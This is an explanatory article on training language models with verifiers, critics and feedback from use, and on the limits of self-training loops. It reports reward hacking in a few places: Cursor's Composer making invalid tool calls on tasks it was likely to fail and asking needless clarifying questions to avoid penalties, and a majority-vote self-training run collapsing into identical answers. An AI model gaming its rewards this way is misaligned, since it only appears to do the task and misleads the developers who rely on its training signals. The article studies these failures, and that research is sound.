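In each iteration, the researchers first trained the verifier. They then started the generator from the verifier's weights and trained it on the verifier's grades. Finally, they combined the generation and verification skills in one checkpoint, from which they trained the next verifier.

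The two models mostly cooperate. A better generator writes proofs with subtler faults, which are harder for the verifier to grade. But the verifier is rewarded for accurate grades, so it gains nothing by failing a good proof.

New proofs need new labels, and expert grading is slow. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by having the verifier analyse each proof many times. When an analysis reported a fault, they ran several meta-verifications and took a majority vote on whether the fault was real. The proof received the lowest grade that any analysis gave it, provided enough of the analyses giving that grade passed this vote. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. The program discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two iterations, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and checks found that they agreed well with experts' judgement.

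Repeating the analysis makes the labels more reliable when the verifier catches a fault only occasionally. If each analysis has a 10% chance of catching it, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the verifier cannot recognise a certain kind of fault, all 64 analyses will miss it. The proof then gets a score of 1, and the next verifier learns from that label to accept such proofs. The experts' grades guide the first verifier directly, but they guide later ones only through labels that earlier verifiers produced.

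### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs in context, as it had been trained to do, using analyses that had found faults. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, for up to 16 rounds.

Mathematicians graded the final proofs for the competition problems. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and reached gold-medal level on the 2024 Chinese olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120; the top human score was 90. In a test without revision, it also outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. That comparison is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs and the model had been trained to score well on that verifier. When the model did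 not fully solve a competition problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof.

These scores do not separate the effect of alternating the two models from the effects of a strong starting model and a great deal of computation. Other systems have since done better. A model from RedNote, the Chinese company also called Xiaohongshu, earned a perfect score at the IMO in July 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42 the year before. A Huawei system also scored 100%, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). A perfect score does not show how a system was trained, so it is not evidence for this method in particular.

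### Judging reasoning one slice at a time

A closer relative of the GAN appeared in December 2025. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model that solves maths problems, the reasoner, together with a discriminator that judges its reasoning. A program cuts the reasoning into slices of up to about 320 tokens, and the discriminator marks each slice as sound or unsound. The reasoner earns

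R_reasoner = R_answer + (share of slices marked sound),

where R_answer is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Even when every attempt at a problem fails, the attempts can earn different rewards, so the reasoner still has something to learn from.

The discriminator's reward also has two parts. The first is the GAN objective, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 in place of real images. It makes the two models compete, because the discriminator gains by telling the reasoner's slices from R1's, and the reasoner gains when its slices pass for R1's. The second part, weighted half as much, rewards the discriminator for marking slices "sound" when the final answer is right and "unsound" when it is wrong. R1's reasoning and the correct answers serve as fixed references for the training.

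Neither anchor directly measures whether a slice is sound. Suppose a solution has ten slices and only the last contains a mistake, which makes the final answer wrong. A discriminator that correctly marks nine slices as sound and the last as unsound matches the final answer's correctness on only one slice, while a discriminator that marks all ten as unsound matches it on all ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the final answer is a noisy signal. The GAN objective has a different weakness, since it also rewards the discriminator for rejecting good reasoning that looks unlike R1's.

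Training gives no separate reward for the explanations that accompany the discriminator's marks. In one example, the reasoner wrongly claimed that every multiple of 4 is the difference of two positive squares. The discriminator rejected the slice and gave the correct counterexample, 4. But it also suggested that the claim fails whenever a quarter of the number is the square of a prime, which is false for 36, since 36/4 = 3² and 36 = 10² − 8². DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to catch this kind of error, in which a correct verdict comes with a partly wrong explanation.

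The method still improved results on all seven maths benchmarks. The gains were largest on hard problems. A Llama-based reasoner with 8 billion weights rose from 43.7% to 53.7% on the 2024 AIME, and a Qwen-based one with 7 billion rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. On the easier GSM8K, the gains were about two points. For the Qwen model, Liu and colleagues also tested simpler versions:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
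|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| The same, with an ordinary fixed critic | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| With a fixed critic fine-tuned to judge slices | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| With that critic training alongside the reasoner | 61.3% | 44.3% |

An ordinary critic added almost nothing to the scores. Training the critic to judge slices, on examples labelled by OpenAI's o4-mini, added about two points over plain reinforcement learning. Letting the critic keep learning added another 2.7 points on the 2024 test and 2.3 on the 2025 test. Each of these last gains amounts to less than one extra problem, though the scores are averages over 30 runs. Joint training took 19 hours, compared with 16 for plain reinforcement learning.

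The discriminator can also work without answers. When the reasoner stopped after three slices and trained only on the discriminator's marks, it reached 57.7% on the 2024 AIME in 6 hours. This could help with tasks that have no checkable answer, but the reasoner's reward then no longer depends on the answer. Liu and colleagues warn that in joint training the discriminator may start scoring too leniently, and the reasoner may learn to write plausible steps with little substance.

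### Errors planted on purpose

If one model inserts an error into a correct solution, the error's location is already known, so no person has to label it. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a game between two fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step from a solution to include a subtle mistake, and the critic has to say whether a given step is correct. If the critic catches the mistake, it earns +1 and the generator −1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed. The game needs a check that the altered step is really wrong, because otherwise the generator could win by making harmless changes that the critic rightly accepts.

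The researchers had a third model, the solver, finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They kept the pair only if the original step led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never did. This test is strict but indirect, since the solver could fail to reach the right answer even from a correct step. Without the penalty for steps that failed to mislead the solver, the share of the generator's steps that misled it fell from 21.5% before the game began to 12.1%.

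Over two rounds, the critic's average score for judging steps on ProcessBench, a benchmark of maths solutions with human labels, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. Progress was less smooth on another set of human-labelled steps. After the first round, the critic rejected more steps, both correct and incorrect. It caught 86% of the wrong steps, up from 74%, but accepted only 59% of the correct ones, down from 68%. After the second round, it judged about three quarters of each kind correctly.

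The two models also have to be fairly evenly matched. After one round, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on their contests lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers got the final 77.7% by pairing the new generator with the original critic instead, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a related problem in training a model to detect false statements. Even after a single round, the detector soon had little left to learn from the updated generator's errors, so training had to keep alternating between the two models.

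A critic trained in this way can guide other models by rejecting faulty steps as they write. With its help, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47.0% to 54.5% on MATH500, slightly below the 55.6% it reached by voting among five answers. Combining the two raised the score to 62.8%, so the critic improved on what voting achieved alone.

Safety training can use a similar arrangement, in which one model acts as an attacker and another learns to defend against it.

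### Critics rewarded for useful advice

No solver can test whether a story has a weak ending. For this kind of writing, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooperative method. A critic model comments on a draft, and a second model, the actor, revises it. The critic is rewarded when its advice helps.

Rewarding the critic whenever the revision improves can give it credit for advice the actor ignored. For example, a critic might complain about the dialogue while the actor improves the ending instead. Rewarding critiques that look good is also flawed, because the actor may be unable to carry them out. In a preliminary test, a judge rated critiques from larger critics more highly, yet the revisions were on average hardly better.

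Kim and colleagues therefore gave a judge model the prompt, the draft, the critique and the revision. The judge gave a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether that aspect of the text improved, and whether the result still suited the prompt. This score was the critic's reward. The critic wrote four critiques of each draft, and the actor revised the draft once for each critique, so differences in score came mainly from the critiques. The researchers then trained the actor to prefer its better revisions to its first drafts. They alternated between training the two models for three rounds.

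On WritingBench, the first drafts of an actor with 8 billion weights improved as follows:

| Critic used to train the actor | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.33 |
| A much larger model with 120 billion weights, untrained | 75.41 |
| Rewarded for good-looking critiques | 75.18 |
| Rewarded for better revisions | 75.63 |
| Rewarded for useful advice | 75.96 |
| The same, taking turns with the actor | 76.72 |

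Most of the gain came from training on revisions, regardless of which critic had prompted them. The new reward and the alternation together added only about one point. Still, in blind comparisons of texts for 50 prompts, people preferred the alternating version 36 times and the one-stage version 5 times.

A separate experiment tested whether the critique's content mattered. Before the actor was trained, revising with the trained critic's advice raised the score by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 for revising with no critique and 0.55 for revising with a critique of some other text. About a third of the improvement would therefore have come from a second attempt alone, but the rest depended on advice about that particular draft.

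The judge, a model with 120 billion weights, stays fixed while the generator and critic train. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best critique as the judge for 89.5% of prompts. This agreement makes it unlikely that the critic learned only one judge's quirks, although two judges can share a preference for writing that merely sounds impressive.

### A critic that learned shortcuts

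A critic can be very accurate and still be useless to the generator. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator to write Qwen-style reasoning that could have led to a given answer, and a critic to distinguish it from reasoning that a Qwen model had actually written. The two compete as in a GAN, with the real Qwen reasoning as the reference. The goal was to produce training material for small models when a stronger model's provider supplies only answers.

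Wang first tried a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, it had learned shortcuts for telling genuine text from generated text. It did well even on examples it had not trained on, but the generator could not learn from its scores. If a critic recognises generated text by a superficial feature and scores all of it near zero, the scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator, and stopped its initial training once the critic gave the genuine text a probability at least 0.2 higher than the generated text.

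Size may not be the whole explanation. The discriminator that Liu and colleagues used with their Qwen-based reasoner helped even though it had 1.5 billion weights, about a fifth as many as the reasoner. It had first trained on labelled judgements, and part of its reward depended on correct answers, whereas Wang's critic only had to recognise a style.

After five rounds, a separate judge model gave the generated reasoning an average probability of 0.68 of being genuine, up from 0.54 and close to the 0.66 it gave the real text. When the critic picked the best of four attempts, the average rose to 0.82, higher than the real text's score. These scores measure how closely the generated reasoning resembles real text, and the critic never checked whether the reasoning was correct.

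The generated text was useful for training. A small Qwen model scored 59.5% on one coding test after training on it, compared with 52.4% after training on the reasoning that Claude Fable 5 had written for the same answers. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the scores varied widely during training.

### When both models make the same mistake

A generator and a critic that share an error can agree perfectly, and even running code may not expose the error. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) demonstrated this in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* by training a small Qwen model to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote programming tasks with solutions, a program ran the solutions to produce an answer key, and the model trained on its own answers that matched the key.

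Suppose the task is to count the numbers in the list 3, 5, 7, 9 that are at most 7. The right answer is 3, but the model's solution counts only numbers less than 7, so it returns 2, and training rewards that answer. In the rounds the researchers checked, the answer key contained this mistake in all 1,302 tasks where it could appear. After three rounds of training, the model gave the right answer no more than 3% of the time.

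The share of right answers rose to between 23% and 58% when the original model, which did not have the planted mistake, wrote the solutions for the key. This model was an unusually good critic because the researchers knew in advance that it lacked the error. In practice, a developer who picks a second model cannot know which errors it shares with the first. Choosing a model from another company may not avoid shared errors. Chauhan and colleagues cite a study by Zhou in which judges from other model families also accepted answers that one judge model had wrongly accepted.

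A correct answer key also fails to correct a mistake if the model never gives a right answer to reward. This training used only tasks that the model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. If the model makes a mistake 99% of the time, the chance of at least one right answer in eight is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, so training discards most of the tasks that could correct the mistake. The model made another planted mistake about this often. The rate hardly changed in one run of six rounds, but in another run it began to fall after a slow start.

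Correcting one mistake could introduce another. In nearly all the training tasks, the limit appeared in the list, so the model learned to count an extra number without learning exactly when to do so. Asked how many numbers in 3, 5, 9 are at most 7, it increasingly counted the 9 as well. In the longest run, accuracy on the type of question it had originally got wrong reached 88%, but on lists without the limit, its correct answers fell from 37 out of 50 to 23.

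## Systems that update their weights from use

Developers usually collect data on how people use a model and train a new version on it months later. A few systems shorten this delay to hours or minutes, or train a model while it is still working on a problem. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, counts updates to stored information, as well as to a model's weights, as continual learning. The bank agent that Tablan and colleagues tested learned only by storing notes. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates the weights of models that its customers use, with a delay of hours, but the faster systems are still experimental.

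### A coding model with a new version every five hours

Cursor's editor has a built-in agent, Composer, that edits files and runs commands for programmers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains Composer on its users' reactions. Each cycle has four steps:

- Programmers work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
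- A program turns the users' responses into rewards.
- The training program updates all of Composer's weights.
- Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including a benchmark called CursorBench, and releases it if they show no significant decline.

A training cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The short cycle keeps training nearly on-policy, because the rewards measure the behavior of almost the same model that Cursor is updating. Users' reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch, in which one programmer's complaint has little effect. A long session could span two checkpoints, but the second would reflect all users' sessions rather than the corrections from that session in particular.

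Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. With the new training, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. They are probably relative changes, so if 10% of replies had drawn a dissatisfied message before, about 9.7% would afterwards. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Composer's training rewards, so they are better evidence that the training works as designed than that the code improved.

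### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer learned to raise its reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. A task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, whereas a discarded example has no effect on training, as if its reward were zero. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

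The other case was harder to fix because the behaviour is sometimes right. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose points for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward continued to favour questions however rarely Composer edited, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

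Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use than in simulated tasks, because people who need working code will reject faults that a benchmark can miss. That seems plausible for broken code, but a needless question bothers users less, and the company caught that pattern only through its monitoring.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor had used this kind of training earlier on Tab, a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

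The post explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by showing the suggestion only when p is above 25%. Tab's zero reward for doing nothing is deliberate, since silence is often the right choice. Composer's clarifying questions exploited a similar zero where Cursor had not intended one.

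The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned to leave out suggestions they would have rejected.

Cursor also trains on written feedback, though not from live users. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, its developers did this before release by inserting short hints into the context where the model had made mistakes. For example, when the model had called a tool that did not exist, the hint listed the available tools. The developers then used self-distillation to train the model to work without the hints.

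### Lessons from play

Most developers have no access to the environments where their models are used and no score for the results, unlike a company that runs its own editor and can see whether an edit survives. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such cases that needs only a written record of each attempt. The model reads these records and writes down general lessons. Self-distillation then trains the lessons into the weights, with a frozen copy of the model as the self-teacher. The developer releases the updated model, collects new records and repeats the process.

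The researchers tested this on two text games rather than with users. In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a small grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban the player must push a box onto a target. The researchers left the rules out of the instructions, so the model had to work them out from the game's messages, such as a report that it had hit a wall. The table shows how often Qwen models won before and after one round of training.

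| Game and model | Source of experience | No experience | Experience in context | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 4 billion weights | Raw records of games | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Sokoban, 4 billion weights | Written lessons | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights | Lessons from a larger model | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights | Its own lessons | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

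Training on the raw records barely helped, so it mattered that the model turned them into lessons. Training on the lessons also worked better than keeping them in the context. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the extra game positions in the training data, which gave the student practice that the self-teacher had not had when it wrote the lessons. Further rounds raised the scores again, and by the third round the small model's replies on Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter. Its score on an instruction-following test stayed close to the original, but fell when the researchers trained it on text that the self-teacher had written.

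The Frozen Lake gains may not extend far beyond the game. Each map has nine squares, two of which are holes. If the start and the goal are always in opposite corners, as in the game's original rules, there are only 21 ways to place the holes. The 128 test maps would then have to include duplicates, and would probably repeat many of the training maps too.

### An adapter that updates in the background

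*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) offers continual learning as a service. A developer's agent sends requests to the service as it would to any other chat model. The service stores each exchange with a score from a verifier, a program that checks the result. Meanwhile, a second chip trains a LoRA adapter on the stored exchanges, and the service loads each new version without interrupting the agent.

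GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so it doesn't work in live use, where a user sends a message once and sees one reply. Data is also scarce, so the service reuses each exchange for many updates. Reuse has a limit because old exchanges come from earlier versions of the model. With one of the training methods, results improved as the service kept exchanges for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

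In the test, Qwen3-8B had to follow a set of complicated rules while another model, which adapted its approach as Qwen improved, tried to make it break them. Without training, Qwen followed the rules in 27.2% of the scenarios. Putting examples from earlier scenarios in its context did not help (24.1%). After training on all 100 scenarios with SDPO, it followed the rules in 75.2%.

That last figure covers the scenarios Qwen had trained on. On scenarios it had not yet trained on, the average was 61.2% with SDPO and 28.3% with examples in the context. Training also caused less forgetting, with a loss of 4.2 points on earlier scenarios compared with 8.9.

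Training on conversations with an attacker made Qwen more resistant to attack, even though hostile users are one of the main reasons to keep weights fixed. This worked because the verifier set the reward. If the reward had been the attacker's satisfaction, the same process would have trained Qwen to comply. Fallah and colleagues call the system a prototype and describe no test of a new adapter before it goes into use.

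### The user's next message

Few conversations have a verifier, but in many the user replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses that reply as the feedback in SDPO. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user writes "I said YES or NO only". With this complaint in the context, the words after "YES" become much less probable, so the update makes the model less likely to write them.

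An unrelated reply has little effect. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the probabilities of the words in the email hardly changed, so there was almost nothing to learn. The method therefore needs no separate program to decide which replies contain feedback.

The algorithm can update the model after every message, but for their main test the researchers used logged conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback and, in a separate run, on 14,000 chosen at random.

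| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but consistent for the selected conversations and mostly disappear for the random ones. They do not come from copying GPT-4. When the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Learning from the users' replies instead raised the score from 37.9 to 46.1.

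The method adapted to individuals much faster. One simulated user liked short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon changed its style to match. However, the same Qwen model played both the user and the judge, and real people are less consistent than a simulated user. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method cannot distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

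Style is easy to describe in a note, so it is a weak argument for changing weights. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) includes a harder case, in which a model had to infer what a traveller wanted from the flights they had chosen. The model wrote down guesses about the traveller's preferences, rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and revised them as more choices came in. These notes alone raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 41.7% to 46.8%. Self-distillation on the raw history raised it to 74.4%, and the two together raised it to 76.0%. Training helped more than notes, but the training data came from hundreds of travellers, so the model probably learned more about how to read such choices in general than about any one person.

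### Writing its own study material

SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trains on a new text as soon as the text arrives. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, noticed that the original wording is often poor training material, and had the model rewrite it first. The method has an inner and an outer loop:

- In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. A program trains a LoRA adapter on this list and then asks the model questions about the passage, which is no longer in the context.
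- In the outer loop, the program compares five such lists for each passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before it had seen the passages and 33.5% after training on their original text. Training on its own lists raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, training on its lists gave 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% from training on lists by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the researchers trained the model on 200 passages together, it scored 43.8% with SEAL.

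In a second test, the model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, including whether to create extra examples by rotating or flipping the given ones, and how fast to learn. Its choices led to a correct answer 29 times out of 40 (72.5%), up from 8 (20%) without the outer loop. The researchers had picked only puzzles that the model could solve with well-chosen settings, and it solved them all with a configuration designed by people.

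SEAL's outer loop is slow because scoring a single list requires training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five lists per passage, require 500 trials, or roughly four to six hours if they run one after another. The loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions while it still has the passage in its context, but they did not test this.

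The updates also interfered with one another, so the model's answers about earlier passages gradually got worse as it learned new ones. In MIT's account of the work, Zweiger described fully deployed self-adapting models as "still far off".

### Training on a single problem

The shortest delay comes from training a model on the problem it is trying to solve. Hübotter and colleagues did this with SDPO on programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. The model wrote 16 programs, a computer ran them and returned the errors, and SDPO used those errors to update the weights before the model tried the same problem again.

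On the nine hardest problems, the original model had less than a 3% chance of finding any solution in 64 attempts, or fewer than one success in about 2,100 attempts on average. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing until an attempt succeeds, but with SDPO it can learn from the error messages before then.

The researchers compared SDPO with two methods that don't update the weights. One made independent attempts, and the other kept the feedback from earlier attempts in the context, as a long conversation would. After 2,750 attempts, SDPO had found a solution in 53.2% of runs, independent attempts in 41.5%, and the conversation in 35.6%. To reach a 22% chance of a solution, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative. On a larger set of 19 hard problems, the final figures were closer, at 78% for SDPO, 72.3% for independent attempts and 68.4% for the conversation.

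This is an unusually direct comparison between keeping feedback in the context and training on it, and keeping it in the context did worse than ignoring the feedback. This may be partly because the prompt was limited to 32,000 tokens. On the hardest problems, it filled up after about 1,000 attempts, and the program then dropped the oldest feedback. A million-token context would fill up much later, so a model with one might gain less from training.

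After reading the feedback once, the model had a success rate below 1% on almost all of these problems and zero on 78% of them. Its predictions still contained enough information to improve the next attempts slightly, and the improvements added up. SDPO solved one problem that neither alternative ever solved, first succeeding on attempt 321, after about 20 updates. But the hardest set has only nine problems, so each counts for 11 percentage points, and a single problem could account for most of SDPO's lead there. The comparison also counts attempts and leaves out the computation needed for the updates.

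### How much comes from the model's own judgement

These systems differ in who receives the new weights and in what happens before they receive them. All of them depend on information from outside the model.

| System | When the weights change | Who gets the new weights | Tests before release | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | About every five hours | Users who let Cursor choose the model | Cursor's test suites | Users' reactions |
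| Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Tab's users | None described | Accepted and rejected suggestions |
| Online Experiential Learning | After each round of games | Nobody outside the experiment | None described | The games' messages |
| CLaaS | In the background during use | The agent connected to the service | None described | The verifier's score |
| Learning from the next message | After a reply, or later from logs | Nobody outside the experiment | None described | The user's reply |
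| SEAL | After each new passage | Nobody outside the experiment | None described | The passage, and questions with answers |
| SDPO on one problem | After every 16 attempts | Only the run on that problem | None, but tests check every program | Test results and error messages |

The models do contribute to their own training. In Dong and colleagues' games, the model critiqued its own play by working out from a record of its moves what it should have done differently, but the game had already reported that the player was in a hole. SEAL's model wrote its own study material, but the facts came from the passage and the rewards depended on questions written by others.

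The method that learns from the next message would need only a small change to train on an unaided critique. A developer could replace the user's reply with the model's own critique. Updates would then make the slow summing loop less likely, but they would also make a correct answer less likely after GPT-3.5's mistaken review of the yogurt problem.

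## What happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own judgement

Suppose a developer trained a model on its own critiques after every answer, for many rounds, without tests, user reactions or reference answers. There is a simple argument that the model could never learn anything new about the world, and a good reply that it might still get better at answering questions.

### Why a closed loop adds no information

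Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, set out the argument. Let X stand for the facts that determine which answers are right, and Zₜ for the model's weights after t rounds. The model writes some training data Dₜ, and training on that data produces the next weights, Zₜ₊₁. If nothing enters from outside, each step depends only on the previous one and on chance:

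X → Zₜ → Dₜ → Zₜ₊₁.

The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much someone could learn about X by examining Z. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, no step in such a chain can increase it, so

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

Even a thousand rounds of self-critique would therefore add no information about a composer's birth year to the model's weights. In practice, repeated training also loses information. If the model finds a correct solution once in a thousand attempts, a round of 500 answers has a 61% chance of missing it.

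With an outside signal S, such as a test result, the limit becomes I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ). The second term is the information S adds about X beyond what the weights already contain. Li, Sun and Deng also count a fixed judge as an outside signal, because it does not change with the model. A frozen copy of the original model could therefore restore information that later versions had lost, but it could not add any that the original lacked.

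In one example, a judge worked out from a conversation what the user wanted, decided whether a reply met those wishes, and then trained on its own earlier decisions. The replies stayed the same from round to round, but the judge accepted fewer and fewer of them until it rejected nearly all of them, even though each critique looked plausible on its own.

A training loop can run without people and still take in new information from outside the model. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes faster code and times it on a trusted benchmark, where the timings are the new information.

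### How a closed loop can still help

A model can become more accurate without gaining information. In a satisfiability problem, the formula determines which assignments work, so a solution adds no information beyond the formula. But finding a solution can take a long search, and a model that trains on the solutions it has found and checked may need to search less next time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. The model rates its own answers, and training moves probability towards those it rates highly. In one version, the target is

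p_new(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · e^(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the model's rating of answer y and a smaller β gives the rating more influence. The simplest rating is the log-probability of the answer, ln p(y | x). With β = 1, the new probabilities are then proportional to the squares of the old ones.

If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, sharpening by squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the right answer's probability to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.12) = 57%. If a single wrong answer has the other 60%, the same calculation lowers the right answer's probability to 31%. Sharpening helps only if the model's ratings are higher for better answers, and the usual methods also require the model to already give good answers some probability.

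In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 complete answers often gave better results than choosing the most probable token at each step. Training on answers chosen this way also improved some models, so at least part of the gain could last.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that when an observer has limited computation, working out the consequences of data can create something new to learn. Standard information theory instead assumes an observer with unlimited computation, who would see every consequence at once.

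### Three judges

A small calculation shows how much depends on the judge. A model answers 40% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts or rejects each answer. The model then trains on the accepted answers until it produces right and wrong answers in the same proportions. If the judge accepts a share h of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

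0.4h / (0.4h + 0.6w).

A model might get 40% of its answers right. If an informative judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, then 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12) = 73% of the accepted answers are right. If the judge is no better than chance and accepts half of each, the share is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.30) = 40%, the same as before judging.

Now suppose three quarters of the wrong answers, or 45% of all answers, contain the same mistake. The judge accepts 90% of these answers, 50% of the right ones and 20% of the other wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then 0.20/(0.20 + 0.405 + 0.03) = 31%. The table continues the calculation for three rounds with the same judges.

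| Judge | Right after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Answers accepted in rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 73% | 91% | 98% | 44%, 64%, 75% |
| No better than chance | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Favours a common error | 31% | 21% | 13% | 64%, 74%, 81% |

The judge accepts more answers each round whether the model is improving or getting worse, so a developer who saw only the judge's verdicts could not tell which was happening. Using the model as its own judge adds another problem, because each update also changes the judge.

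### Training on a majority vote

A model can judge its own answers by majority vote, a simple method that accepts the most common answer even when it is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model this way, with 32 answers to each problem. On two of the three training sets, the trained model's best scores on new competition problems were about twice the original model's and matched those from training on the correct answers.

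On the third set, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had started to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This is reward hacking, since 32 identical answers always agree with the majority.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why voting works as well as it does at first. Each update combines many problems, and wrong votes push the weights in different directions, so their effects mostly cancel out. The researchers tested this by corrupting correct labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the one produced by the correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

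Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. Reversing the same share by a rule, choosing the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, lowered the cosine with the correct direction to 0.29. At 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. A mistake that recurs across many questions, like the one in the third toy case, distorts the update in the same way.

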